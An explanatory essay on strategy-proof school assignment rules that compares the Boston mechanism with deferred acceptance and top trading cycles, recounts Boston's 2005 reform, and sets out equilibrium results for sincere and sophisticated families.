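# Strategy-proofness as protection for unsophisticated families in school choice

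## What is a strategy-proof school assignment rule, and whom could it protect?

School choice lets families ask for a particular public school instead of sending every child to the nearest one. Popular schools cannot take everyone who asks, and because public schools charge no fees, districts cannot use price to decide who gets in. Many districts therefore collect a ranked list of schools from each family and use a fixed rule to assign students based on the lists. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof if a family can never do better than to list schools in its true order of preference. Under other rules, a family can sometimes get a better school by listing them in a false order, which favours parents who understand the rule and have time to plan around it. Boston gave up a rule of that kind in 2005. Since then, economists and school officials have defended strategy-proofness partly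 on grounds of fairness, arguing that it protects families who cannot work out how to rank schools strategically.

### Students, schools and priorities

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, set out the problem in the form that economists still use. Each student ranks the schools without ties, and each school has a fixed number of seats and a priority order over the students. State or local rules fix the priorities in advance, so they don't reflect a school's opinion of a child. Boston at that time had four priority classes, in this order: children with a sibling at the school who also lived within walking distance, other siblings, other children from the walking zone, and everybody else. Economists call such priorities coarse because they leave many children tied, and a lottery breaks the ties within each class.

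An assignment places each student at one school, or at none, and gives no school more students than it has seats. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) gives the current definitions of two standards for judging assignments that recur throughout the literature, stability and Pareto efficiency. A student has justified envy if a school she prefers to her own assignment admitted someone with lower priority there. An assignment is stable if nobody has justified envy, no seat that somebody wants stays empty, and nobody is placed at a school she finds unacceptable. An assignment is Pareto efficient if no change could help one student without hurting another. Efficiency depends only on students' preferences, because schools are treated here as objects to hand out, with no interests of their own.

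Strategy-proofness is a property of an assignment rule, not of any one assignment. A rule is strategy-proof if, whatever a student's true ranking and whatever lists the other students submit, submitting her true ranking gets her a school she likes at least as much as the one she would get with any other list. In game theory, this makes telling the truth a dominant strategy, meaning that a false list may do equally well but never better, whatever the others do.

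A rule that is not strategy-proof is manipulable. The term covers very different rules, because a rule is manipulable if there is even one situation in which someone could gain by submitting a false list. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez point to a version of the American clearinghouse for hospital interns that interns could manipulate in principle, but with so little chance of success that they still did best to be honest. They did not think that families could do best by being honest under Boston's rule.

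### Three rules

The Boston mechanism, also known as immediate acceptance, works in rounds. In round 1, the district gives each school's seats to the students who ranked that school first, in order of priority, until it runs out of seats or of those students. These assignments are final. In round 2, the district fills the remaining seats in the same way, using the second choices of students who still have no place. Round 3 uses third choices, and so on.

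Deferred acceptance (DA) goes back to a 1962 paper by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. A computer runs the procedure after students submit their lists. Each student first applies to her top choice. Each school holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Every rejected student then applies to the next school on her list. That school considers the new applicants together with the students it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others, who may include students it held earlier. When a step brings no rejections, the provisional places become final. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (Ortega, 2026) presents the Boston rule and DA as differing only in that acceptances are permanent under Boston and tentative under DA.

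Top trading cycles (TTC) lets students trade priorities. In effect, a student with top priority at a school she does not much want can exchange it for a seat at one she prefers. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. Because the numbers of students and schools are finite, this always produces at least one loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school she points to and leaves the process, and a school leaves when its last seat is filled. The remaining students and schools then point again.

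Deferred acceptance (DA) and top trading cycles (TTC) are both strategy-proof if families may list as many schools as they like. DA always gives a stable assignment, and TTC always gives a Pareto efficient one. Most districts that have adopted one of the two have chosen DA. According to Che and colleagues, New Orleans is the only school system to have used TTC. It switched to DA after a year.

### One small market

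Three students and three schools with one seat each are enough to show how the rules come apart. Everyone submits her true ranking.

| Student | True ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | b, c, a | b | 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | a, b, c | c | 2, 3, 1 |

Under the Boston mechanism, students 1 and 2 both apply to b in round 1, and student 2 gets the seat because of higher priority. Student 3 is the only one to rank a first and gets it. Student 1 applies to a in round 2, but it is full, so she gets c, her last choice, in round 3.

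DA begins with the same three applications. School b holds student 2 and rejects student 1, while school a holds student 3. Student 1 then applies to school a, which holds her and drops student 3 because student 1 has higher priority there. Student 3 applies to school b, where she has the highest priority, so school b drops student 2. Student 2 applies to school c, which is empty. The final assignment is student 1 at school a, student 2 at school c and student 3 at school b.

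Boston gives two students their first choice and one her last, while DA gives all three their second choice. The Boston assignment is not stable, because student 1 would rather attend school a, where she outranks student 3. The DA assignment is stable but not Pareto efficient, because students 1 and 3 would both prefer to swap schools. That swap would give student 2 justified envy at school b. A later section discusses this conflict between stability and Pareto efficiency.

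Boston also gives many students their first choice in larger markets. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega 2025) considers large markets with as many one-seat schools as students and with rankings drawn at random. If all students tell the truth, Boston gives about 63 per cent of them their first choice. When *n* students each pick one of *n* schools at random, the chance that a given school is nobody's first choice is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches 37 per cent as *n* grows. Every other school fills its seat in round 1 with someone who ranked it first. Under DA, the share of students who get their first choice shrinks towards zero in the same setting. Average placement differs much less. In Ortega's 2026 simulations with 10,000 students, the average student got roughly her eighth choice under Boston (8.44) and her tenth under DA (9.74).

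These comparisons flatter Boston, since they assume truthful lists under a rule that gives families a reason not to submit them.

### Why a failed first choice is costly under one rule and free under the other

Student 1 has a good claim on school a. Under Boston she loses it by asking for b first. By the time the district looks at her second choice, a has gone for good to a student with lower priority. Had she ranked a first, she and student 3 would have met there in round 1 and she would have won. With the others' lists unchanged, the false list a, b, c gets her a and the true list gets her c. (When the others start to calculate as well, the outcome shifts again, as the section on sincere and sophisticated students shows.)

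*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) explains that under the Boston mechanism, a student's effective priority at a school depends on where she ranks it. Everyone who ranks the school first goes ahead of everyone who ranks it second, and they go ahead of everyone who ranks it third. The official priorities for siblings and neighbours only order students who gave the school the same rank. The longer working-paper version gives an example in which a student has the highest priority at a two-seat school but ranks it second, and both seats go to students with lower priority. She would have been certain of a seat if she had ranked the school first.

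Under DA, a student's official priority at a school counts the same no matter when she applies. Student 1 applies to school a one step after student 3 but still gets the seat because she has higher priority there, so trying for school b first did not hurt her chances at school a.

That is most of the intuition for why truthful ranking is safe under DA, but it isn't quite a proof. Her application to b might have set off a chain of rejections that sent a stronger rival to a, and then she would have done better to apply to a first. Lester Dubins and David Freedman (1981) and Alvin Roth (1982) proved that a student can never gain by skipping a school in this way. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) gives a more transparent way to see this.

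Under one simple rule, students take turns in a fixed order, and each takes her favourite among the seats that are left. A student has no reason to name her second favourite, because the seats still on offer depend only on the students before her, and naming her favourite gets it. Districts cannot use this rule because a child's priority differs from school to school, but the reasoning carries over. A student's menu is the set of schools she could get by submitting some list or other, with everyone else's lists held fixed, so her own list cannot change it. Gonczarowski and colleagues credit Peter Hammond (1979) with the theorem that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when every student always receives her favourite school from her menu. If her true list always gets her the best school that any list could, no false list can do better. Conversely, if no false list can ever do better, her true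 list must already get her the best school on her menu.

Gonczarowski and colleagues found a direct way to work out a student's menu under DA. They run deferred acceptance without her, with the schools applying to the students, and see which student each school gets. Her menu is every school where she has higher priority than that student, plus any acceptable school with an empty seat. With student 1 removed, student 2 ends up at b and student 3 at a, while c stays empty. Student 1 has higher priority than student 3 at a but not than student 2 at b, so her menu is a and c. She prefers a, which is the school DA gave her.

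Under Boston, the same student, facing the same two lists from the others, can also get a or c but never b, so her menu is the same as under DA. Her true list gets her c under Boston, but under DA it gets her a, which she prefers.

On these lists, TTC produces the same assignment as Boston. Student 2 points to b, b to student 3, student 3 to a, and a back to student 2, which leaves c for student 1. Under TTC, however, this cycle forms whatever list student 1 submits, so c is the only school she can get. Strategy-proofness guarantees that no other list would have gotten a student a better school, but she may still end up at a bad one.

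### What it takes to find the best list under Boston

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) divide students into the sincere, who submit their true ranking whatever the rule, and the sophisticated, who submit the list that is best for them given what the others submit. Under the Boston mechanism, finding that list is hard even for a family that knows exactly which schools it likes.

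A family that wants to rank schools strategically needs to know, or guess, how other families will rank them, especially how many will put each school first. It can consult data from earlier years. By 2006, Boston's school department was posting the number of seats at each school and the number of applicants who had ranked it first, second and third. The family also needs to know its child's priority at every school it is considering. Where many children share the same priority, it must also estimate its odds in the lottery, which depend on how many applicants are tied.

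A family's best list also depends on the strength of its preferences, which a ranking does not record. Suppose a family likes b best, a next and c least, and has a 40 per cent chance at b if it ranks b first. School a is certain if ranked first but will be full by round 2, so a family that ranks b first and misses gets c. Let b be worth 100 to the family and c nothing. Ranking b first is then worth 40 on average, and ranking a first is worth whatever a is worth. A family that values a at 30 should rank b first, and one that values it at 60 should rank a first. Both have the same true ranking, so an adviser would have to ask how much they value a before recommending a list.

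Finally, the family must be able to put all this together. In the model that Che and colleagues describe as standard for empirical work, each possible list gives the child a certain chance at each school. The family multiplies each chance by the value of the school, adds up the results, and picks the list with the highest total. Boston allowed five schools on a list, and with twelve schools there are 95,040 ways to fill five places. When past years make it fairly clear which schools a child could get into, one shortcut is to build the list from the bottom up, first settling what the family would do if everything higher on the list had failed. Game theory students learn this method, called backward induction, but few parents will have heard of it.

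These demands are for information and computing ability, and a family can have either without the other. Newcomers to a city may reason well but not know which schools fill up, while long-standing residents may know every school's numbers but not see that a second choice is worth much less than a first. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues identify one such mistake, which is ranking an overdemanded school second. A school is overdemanded if more students rank it first than it has seats. It is therefore full after round 1, and ranking it second wastes a place on the list, whatever the family's preferences. A parent may make this mistake because she does not know that the school is overdemanded, or because she knows but does not realize that ranking it second is a waste.

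Researchers can seldom tell from the submitted lists why a family chose badly, so they have to assume a reason. Che and colleagues describe a study of New Haven that asked families what they believed about their chances and assumed that each submitted the best list given those beliefs. This assumption attributes every bad list to bad information. A study of Barcelona assumed instead that some families calculate correctly and the rest list schools in their true order of preference.

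A strategy-proof rule protects against both kinds of error, so the difference between them may not matter when choosing a rule, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues set it aside for that reason. If a family's true ranking is its best submission whatever others submit, it doesn't need to forecast their lists. It also doesn't need to consider the lottery odds or the strength of its own preferences, or compare alternative lists. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020), a paper on auction design, notes that real participants lack the unbounded computational resources of the agents in economic theory, so they may be unable to work out the best move under a manipulable rule. A family still has to know which schools it prefers, and finding that out can take considerable work.

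### The argument in numbered steps

Under a strategy-proof rule, a family never loses by failing to strategise. This does not imply that families who do not strategise get better schools under such a rule than under Boston, and the small market is a counterexample. All three students there are sincere. When the rule changes from Boston to DA, student 1 moves from her last choice to her second, but students 2 and 3 move from their first choice to their second. The full argument for protection therefore needs more than the theorem about truthful lists.

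1. Under the Boston mechanism, a student's true ranking is sometimes not her best list.
2. Finding the best list takes information and computing ability, and some families have much more of these than others.
3. Families who have less of them submit worse lists. Some of their children miss schools that a better list would have won, and the seats go to the children of families who planned.
4. Under a strategy-proof rule the true ranking is always a best list, so a family needs to know only its own preferences.
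5. Families recognise this, or at any rate act on it, and submit their true rankings.
6. Judged by their own preferences, unsophisticated families do at least as well under the strategy-proof rule as they did under the Boston mechanism.
7. A child's place in a public school should not depend on how skilfully her parents fill in a form.

Therefore, a district that replaces the Boston mechanism with a strategy-proof rule protects its unsophisticated families, and it has a fairness reason to do so.

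Premises 1 and 4 are mathematical, and the examples and theorems above prove them. Premises 2, 3, 5 and 6 are claims about how families behave and which schools their children attend, and could be true in one city and false in another. Someone who rejects premise 6 can still use premises 4, 5 and 7 to defend the narrower conclusion that under a strategy-proof rule, no child goes to a worse school because her parents submitted the wrong list. This protection would have some value even for student 3, who preferred the school that Boston gave her.

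## How did protecting unsophisticated parents become a reason to change Boston's rule?

The idea that a rule can spare people from studying each other is older than school choice. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder there does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to her, and Vickrey saw it as an advantage that she need not spend effort guessing her rivals' bids. Thirty years later Alvin Roth studied British regions that had matched medical graduates to hospital posts with priority rules, a family that includes the Boston mechanism. *The Boston Public School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, recounts that participants gamed each of those rules and the regions abandoned them.

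Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez extended the criticism to schools in their 2003 paper. In *Minimalist Market Design*, an account of several reforms he took part in, Sönmez (2023) recalls that the two had collected the rules of more than a dozen large American districts. They named the Boston mechanism after the city that seemed to have used it first. The education researchers Steven Glazerman and Robert Meyer had already pointed out in 1994 that a parent might do well to list her second favourite school first, so as not to "waste" the top place on a very popular one. The case for reform in Boston added a claim about which families such a rule harms.

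### From a newspaper article to the School Committee

In September 2003 the *Boston Globe* ran a story on the paper. A father of four told the reporter that much of the parents' alienation came from "not making your first choice your first choice". Sönmez sent the article, with four research papers, to Thomas Payzant, the superintendent of Boston's schools. Payzant's staff were upset about the article and had no money for consultants, so Sönmez offered to work for free. In October he, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth met the district's planning team.

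The staff doubted at first that parents were filling in the form strategically. The economists asked them which elementary school was the most popular in the city, and they named the Lyndon. Asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the staff said of course not, because you cannot get into the Lyndon without priority. Their answer described the strategic behaviour they had doubted. They still wanted proof from Boston's own records, so they gave the economists several years of lists and assignments.

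The formula was a small part of a larger dispute over where children should go to school. Education Week (2004) reported that the district was spending $55 million of its $646 million budget on busing, while a vocal group of parents wanted more places close to home. A community task force examined the whole subject. Gehring (2004), in *Boston School Board Defers Overhaul of Student-Assignment Policy*, reported that after months of heated meetings the board was unlikely to make dramatic changes before the 2006–07 school year. The change of formula went ahead separately, and in December 2004 Payzant wrote that the district planned to replace the computerised process.

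### What informed parents did

The West Zone Parents Group was a volunteer association of about 180 members, open to anyone, who met before each admissions season to compare notes. The minutes of its introductory meeting in October 2003 list two recommended strategies. A family could find an undersubscribed school it liked and rank it first, or rank a popular school first and a less popular, "safe" school second.

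Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reproduce e-mails from the group that illustrate the work this took. One family liked the Philbrick school but lived outside its walk zone. It planned to rank the Manning, where it had walk-zone priority, first and the Philbrick second, but began to worry that the Philbrick had become so popular that only families who ranked it first would get in. Another parent replied that two or three younger siblings would probably enter that year, and that they knew two people who were ranking the school first. This parent added that, based on the previous year's numbers, it would be safe to rank the Philbrick second, but that only first choices had got in the year the parent's own family applied. The first family was also looking for a safe school to rank fourth.

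The district gave similar advice. Its 2004 school guide suggested that parents who wanted a better chance at their "first choice" should "consider choosing less popular schools" (the quotation marks around "first choice" are the district's). Staff at its resource centres could name schools that few families had picked. A parent who followed this advice would therefore not submit her true ranking, as she would have if she had simply followed the form.

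### What the district's records showed

Submitted lists are hard to use as evidence because researchers can't see the true rankings behind them. A family that lists a modest school first may be strategising or may love the school. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how often families ranked an overdemanded school second, which, as described earlier, is a mistake whatever the family wants.

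Suppose a family lists X, Y and Z, in that order. School Y has 40 seats and 60 students rank it first, so it is full at the end of round 1. School Z has five seats left. If the family misses X, the district considers it for Y in round 2 and turns it away, while other families' second-choice applications take the five seats at Z. By round 3 Z is full too. Had the family crossed out Y, it would have competed for those five seats in round 2. Crossing out Y could not have hurt its chances at X, since the district looks only at first choices in round 1, and it could not have cost the family a seat at Y, since no second-choice applicant gets one. The deletion can only help with the schools further down. (If the family does get into X, the mistake costs it nothing.)

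Many Boston parents evidently understood this. The figures below are for the 2001–02 school year. All five schools were overdemanded in every year the economists had records for.

| School | Open to | Seats | Ranked it first | Ranked it second | Ranked it third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyndon | West Zone | 50 | 151 | 45 | 30 |
| Quincy | North Zone | 112 | 187 | 35 | 28 |
| Hernandez | whole city | 42 | 115 | 84 | 90 |
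| Young Achievers | whole city | 38 | 132 | 79 | 86 |
| Timilty (middle school) | whole city | 263 | 618 | 536 | 388 |

Far fewer applicants rank the Lyndon and the Quincy second than first. Across the other elementary schools in the West Zone, the number falls much less steeply, from 839 first choices to 655 second choices. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that the drop was largest at schools that had been overdemanded the year before. They estimated that a school with 20 seats and 40 first-choice applicants one year would have about 15 more first choices than second choices the next. This pattern is evidence against the idea that a steep drop reflects taste, for example that families will travel for one outstanding school but otherwise want to stay close to home.

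The pattern looks different at citywide schools. The 536 students who ranked the Timilty second had no chance of getting a seat there. The economists suggest that parents hear about a local school's popularity from neighbours with slightly older children, or from a group like the one in the West Zone, but that no such network forms around a school that draws from the whole city. If so, a parent could be sophisticated about a local school but naive about a citywide one.

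The economists counted mistakes among 15,135 students who applied in the first round for kindergarten, sixth grade or ninth grade. Of these, 2,910 (19 per cent) put two overdemanded schools at the top of their lists. Among that group, 782 (27 per cent) got none of the schools they had listed, compared with between 6 and 7 per cent of all applicants. The economists then reran the Boston mechanism with the second choice deleted from each of the 782 lists. They found that 63 of these students, 46 of them applying to ninth grade, would have got a school further down their list.

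Sixty-three students out of 15,135 is about one in 240, a small number on which to base a reform. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues present it as a lower bound, with good reason. The count includes only students who ended up with no listed school, so it leaves out anyone who got her fourth choice when a better list would have won her third. It also leaves out errors that depend on a family's preferences, such as using the first choice to gamble on a school it only slightly preferred. Deleting the first choice instead of the second would have found a listed school for 308 of the 782. Whether those families were wrong to gamble depends on how much they wanted their first choice, which the records do not show.

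The bound is less exact than it looks. The economists' simulation failed to reproduce more than a thousand of the district's actual assignments, because staff had placed some children by hand and the district had unwritten policies. The economists also changed one family's list at a time and held the others fixed. If all the families had corrected their lists at once, some would have taken seats from each other or from other families. The 63 are therefore missed opportunities, and their number does not measure the harm the rule did to Boston's children as a whole.

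Some families may not have minded going unplaced, because they had gambled on two popular schools with a private school in reserve. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues answer that a family that preferred no place to its third choice could have left that choice off the list. In the working-paper version, they also followed the unplaced students who had ranked two overdemanded schools at the top, had no special priority at the first, and stayed in the public system. The average ninth-grader in this group could have ranked first a school in her walk zone where 47 per cent of students passed the state reading test, but ended up at one where 25 per cent did. For kindergarten, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

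These records support the claim that some families plan well and others badly, and that some who plan badly lose places as a result. They give much less evidence about who those families are. In the group that stayed in the system, the shares of black students and of students on subsidised lunches were only slightly higher than among applicants generally. Unplaced students overall came from every zone and ethnic group. Poor families in Boston may be more likely to submit bad lists, but this study gives only weak evidence of that.

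The study also could not show that unsophisticated families would do better under a different rule, which is the sixth premise of the argument set out above. The economists ran all three rules on the lists families had submitted under the Boston mechanism. For kindergarten, 77.9 per cent of students got their stated first choice under Boston, 73.7 per cent under DA and 74.1 per cent under TTC. The economists offered these figures as reassurance that a switch would do little damage even if parents kept strategising out of habit for a few years. Because the lists were not true rankings, we cannot tell from the comparison which families would gain in the long run.

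### Levelling the playing field

The planning team had already explained the problem to the School Committee, the district's governing body, in October 2004, using an invented pupil called Estella. She wants the Murphy most, then the Channing, then the Perkins. She has a sibling at the Channing, lives within walking distance of the Perkins and has no priority at the Murphy, which is very popular. Her family therefore ranks the Channing first and the Murphy second. The team may not have intended this, but if the Murphy is overdemanded, ranking it second is the mistake the economists were counting. The mistake would seldom hurt Estella, though, because she has sibling priority at the Channing.

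The team repeated the story in May 2005 when it presented Boston Public Schools' *Recommendation to Implement A New BPS Assignment Algorithm* (2005). The team argued that strategising undermines trust in the schools and turns assignment into a gamble, because families cannot know their lottery number or what others will choose. Its concluding slide said that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" and explained that such an algorithm reduces the harm to parents who do not strategise or who do it badly.

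Payzant used the same words in his memo to the School Committee two weeks later, but the argument he called "most compelling" was that families could list their true choices without endangering their chances of a place. That follows from strategy-proofness alone and holds for every family, including the well informed. Promising to level the playing field is a claim about how families fare relative to each other. It assumes that some now lose because others plan better, and it implies that the planners have an advantage to lose.

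At a hearing in November 2004, a member of the West Zone Parents Group objected to a system that "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize", and resented hearing strategising treated as a dirty word. This may simply be a defence of an advantage. It can also be a point about strength of preference, since a family under the Boston mechanism can show how badly it wants a school by risking its first choice on it. DA offers no way to do that, and a later section considers what is lost as a result.

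The leader of the group took a different position at the hearing of 8 June 2005. The leader conceded that parents with a low lottery number who strategise badly are penalised, but said "Don't change the algorithm" and proposed giving parents the resources to make an informed choice. A member of staff would look over each family's list at registration, point out risky choices and suggest a better order.

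The proposal to advise families instead of changing the rule deserves a better answer than it seems to have received. A clerk with last year's figures could have caught most of the errors in the data study, because spotting a wasted second choice doesn't require knowing the family's preferences. Advising on a first choice is harder, because the best one depends on how strongly the family prefers one school to another. The clerk would also have to forecast what thousands of other families would do after receiving their own advice. The proposal would have reduced crude mistakes, but families would still have had to choose strategically.

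Most of the comments the Committee heard that evening went the other way, but there were only six. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues counted two in favour of more transparency, one against the change, one from a parent unhappy with an assignment, and two from people who had worked on the city's choice plan years earlier. One of those two was a father who had been through the process twelve times with four children. He had helped draft the original plan, lost the argument over this part of it, and waited sixteen years for the vote. When people in his neighbourhood called to ask how to get into a popular local school, he had to tell them not to rank their real first choice first.

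He said the system hurt parents in two ways. Those who understand it are angry that they have to misstate what they want. Others, who don't understand it, choose a popular school, don't get a place, and "end up in the administrative assignment bin", where the district sends the child to whichever nearby school still has room. He had always left the Timilty off his own children's lists for that reason. His testimony contains most of the argument for protecting unsophisticated parents, which he had evidently reached without game theory.

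On 20 July 2005 the School Committee voted unanimously for DA. Its members knew the change might look like a failure, because the planning team had told them to expect a smaller share of children to get their first choice once parents were free to name the schools they really wanted.

### Why DA and not TTC

Both candidates, TTC and DA, were strategy-proof, so protecting unsophisticated parents was not by itself a reason to choose one over the other. The task force had recommended TTC in September 2004. When the School Committee asked for guidance the following month, the economists asked whether anyone would mind if two students, each preferring the school in the other's walk zone, traded their priorities. TTC could get both students a school they liked better if nobody minded, but DA was the safer choice if people did, perhaps because a third child with higher priority might lose out.

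At first it seemed that nobody would mind families trading priorities, but opinion shifted as the discussion widened. Payzant wrote that some priorities, such as the one for siblings, belong to a particular child at a particular school and "should not be traded away". The district gives sibling priority so that brothers and sisters can attend school together, and a family that traded it for a place at another school would defeat that purpose. According to Sönmez, officials worried much less about trades in neighbourhood priority.

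Boston Public Schools also objected that families might think they could gain under TTC by listing a school they did not want, in the hope of trading it. This is wrong, because a student can trade on her priority at a school whether or not she lists it, and no false list can improve her result. But a family that made this mistake could be left with the unwanted school. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues replied that TTC's transparency would depend on how much effort the district put into explaining it. Staff judged DA easier to explain, and on that view a strategy-proof rule protects parents only to the extent that they believe what the district tells them about it.

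### Other reasons for the same reform

The district gave several other reasons for the change, which are easy to confuse with protecting unsophisticated parents. Most of them would still apply if every family in Boston were an expert strategist and nobody needed protection from better-informed neighbours.

One reason to change the rule was to improve the district's information. In a memo of 11 May 2005, staff complained that they could not conclude where families truly wanted to enrol because so many choices were strategic. The city was still arguing about busing and school zones, and officials needed to know which schools parents would choose under new boundaries to estimate the transport costs. Expert strategists would have distorted this information at least as much as ordinary parents did.

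Saving parents' time was another reason to change the rule. Under DA, even a family that always strategises perfectly could spend time visiting a kindergarten class instead of finding out how many siblings will enter it. The economists also expected manipulated lists to produce worse matches overall, and a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Sönmez supported this.

Clear advice comes closer to protecting unsophisticated parents. Under a strategy-proof rule, the district can give every parent the same correct instructions. The instructions Payzant set out in September 2005 were to rank schools in true order of preference, ignore popularity, priorities and lottery odds, and list more than six schools if possible. The district could not give such instructions under the Boston mechanism, because good advice differed from family to family. Experts would not need the instructions. They help the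 parents Payzant had in mind, but only if those parents receive and follow them.

### The argument after Boston

In *Why Change School Choice Mechanisms?*, a discussion paper based on the Boston study, Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) extended the case to Cambridge, Denver, Miami-Dade and other districts with similar rules. They inferred from Boston that parents in those districts also faced a complicated strategic problem, and recommended a strategy-proof rule to lift the "strategic burden". Two years later, Pathak and Sönmez tested the slogan about the playing field mathematically, as the next section describes.

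Officials elsewhere said similar things, sometimes without any contact with the economists. England's government complained that the Boston mechanism made parents play an "admissions game" before banning it in 2007. Chicago changed its rule in 2009, in the middle of an admissions round for its selective high schools. Ron Huberman, who ran the city's schools, had learned that high-scoring children were being rejected because of the order in which they had listed schools. He called this terrible, and his officials asked the applicants to rank the schools again under a version of DA. Huberman sympathized with high-scoring children who had filled in the form unwisely, so his complaint was as much about justified envy as about unequal skill.

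Sönmez sees in these episodes a change in the purpose of strategy-proofness. Economic theory had usually treated it as a constraint that a designer must satisfy to get honest information from people. Payzant and those who followed him valued it for its own sake, as a matter of equity.

The argument failed in Seattle. In 2009 the district, which wanted to cut its transport costs, proposed going from DA back to the Boston mechanism. Critics warned that data on past choices would become valuable and give families who had it an advantage over those who did not. The Boston mechanism returned in the 2011–12 school year.

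## What has been proved about sincere and sophisticated students?

Whether the Boston mechanism tilted the playing field, as the planning team's slogan implied, depends on how families who strategise respond to each other and to families who do not. Economists usually study such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a set of lists where no sophisticated student could do better by changing only her own.

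### If every family were an expert

Ergin and Sönmez (2006), in *Games of school choice under the Boston mechanism*, proved that if all students are sophisticated, every equilibrium leads to an assignment that is stable under the students' true preferences. They also proved that every such stable assignment results from some equilibrium.

To prove the first part, suppose the submitted lists lead to an unstable assignment. Then some student would rather attend another school that has an empty seat or admitted someone with lower priority. (If instead she was assigned to a school she finds unacceptable, she can do better by leaving it off her list.) She cannot have ranked the other school first, or she would have got in. If she moves it to the top, she gets in, because the school either still had a seat after round 1 or filled up in round 1 with at least one student whom she outranks. She therefore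 had a better list available, so the original lists were not an equilibrium.

For the converse, take any stable assignment and let each student rank first the school it gives her. Every student is then admitted to that school in round 1. A student who prefers another school cannot get a seat there by ranking it first, because students with higher priority have also ranked it first and filled every seat, so no student can gain by changing her list.

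In the small market with students 1, 2 and 3, DA produces the only stable assignment, which places student 1 at school a, student 2 at c and student 3 at b. If all three are sophisticated, they can reach it under Boston by ranking those schools first. Each then gets her stated first choice, although none gets the school she likes best. Ergin and Sönmez (2003), in *Games of School Choice among Boston Students*, an earlier version of the paper, pointed out that such strategic ranking can inflate official statistics. Education researchers had reported that 74 per cent of Boston's sixth-graders got their first choice in 1991, as did more than 80 per cent of students in Minneapolis in 1993–94. Those figures are shares of stated first choices, so they could reach 100 per cent in a city where every student strategised perfectly.

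Gale and Shapley had shown that DA gives each student the best school she can get in any stable assignment. So if every student is sophisticated, no student does better in any Boston equilibrium than under DA, and some may do worse. No family would then have reason to oppose a switch from Boston to DA. Yet the leader of the West Zone Parents Group had asked Boston to keep the old rule. Pathak and Sönmez explained this request with a model in which some students are sincere.

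### How sincere students lose their priority

In their model, sincere students submit their true rankings and sophisticated students play a Nash equilibrium. A laboratory experiment by Chen and Sönmez gave some grounds for mixing the two, since about one subject in five had told the truth under the Boston mechanism. The sophisticated students know a great deal, including everybody's preferences and which students are sincere. They also know a strict priority order at each school, whereas Boston's parents filled in the form without knowing their lottery numbers. (With ties, the results below can fail, as Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2018), in *Playing on a Level Field*, show.)

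Pathak and Sönmez's main device is a second set of priorities at each school, called augmented priorities. The top class contains all the sophisticated students and the sincere students who rank that school first. The second class contains the sincere students who rank it second, the third class contains those who rank it third, and so on. Students keep their official order within each class. In the small market, let students 1 and 2 be sophisticated and student 3 sincere.

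| School | Official priorities | Student 3 ranks it | Augmented priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1, 3 | first | 2, 1, 3 |
| b | 3, 2, 1 | second | 2, 1, 3 |
| c | 2, 3, 1 | third | 2, 1, 3 |

By Proposition 1, the equilibrium outcomes under Boston are exactly the assignments that are stable under the augmented priorities. Here all three schools have the same augmented priority order, so letting the students choose in that order gives the stable assignment. Student 2 takes b, student 1 takes a, and student 3 is left with c.

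Running the Boston mechanism gives the same answer. Student 1 ranks a first, student 2 ranks b first, and student 3 submits her true list of a, b, c. In round 1, student 3 loses a to student 1. In round 2, she applies to b, where she has the highest official priority, but student 2 already has the seat.

| Student | DA | Boston, all sincere | Boston, only student 3 sincere | Boston, all sophisticated |
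|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (2nd choice) | c (3rd) | a (2nd) | a (2nd) |
| 2 | c (2nd choice) | b (1st) | b (1st) | c (2nd) |
| 3 | b (2nd choice) | a (1st) | c (3rd) | b (2nd) |

Compared with DA, student 2 gains, student 3 loses, and student 1 gets the same school. Student 3 did very well when everyone was sincere, but only because student 1 did not know to rank school a first. Student 2 ranks her true favourite first and would get it even if she were sincere. She gains because student 3 does not realise that school b is the one to ask for.

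The proof of Proposition 1 builds on the argument for the case where every student is sophisticated. A sincere student never has justified envy under the augmented priorities. If the school she ranks third rejects her, for example, its seats have gone to students who ranked it higher, or who also ranked it third and have higher official priority, and the augmented order places all of these students ahead of her. So if an assignment is unstable under these priorities, the student with the complaint must be sophisticated, and she can get a seat at the school she prefers by ranking it first.

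Conversely, Pathak and Sönmez start from an assignment that is stable under the augmented priorities. They show, round by round, that the Boston mechanism produces this assignment when each sophisticated student ranks her assigned school first and the sincere students tell the truth. No sophisticated student can improve on it, because at any school she would prefer, every admitted student has ranked the school first and has higher official priority than she does.

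Real families have faced the same problem as student 3. Ergin and Sönmez quote a court record about Nicholas, a Boston boy who applied to five kindergarten programmes in 1996 and got into none. The seats at his third, fourth and fifth choices had gone to children who already held places there or had listed those programmes first.

### What sophisticated students gain

The equilibrium outcomes, like any set of stable assignments, include one that every student likes at least as much as any other. In this best equilibrium, each sophisticated student gets a school she likes at least as much as the one DA would give her (Proposition 3).

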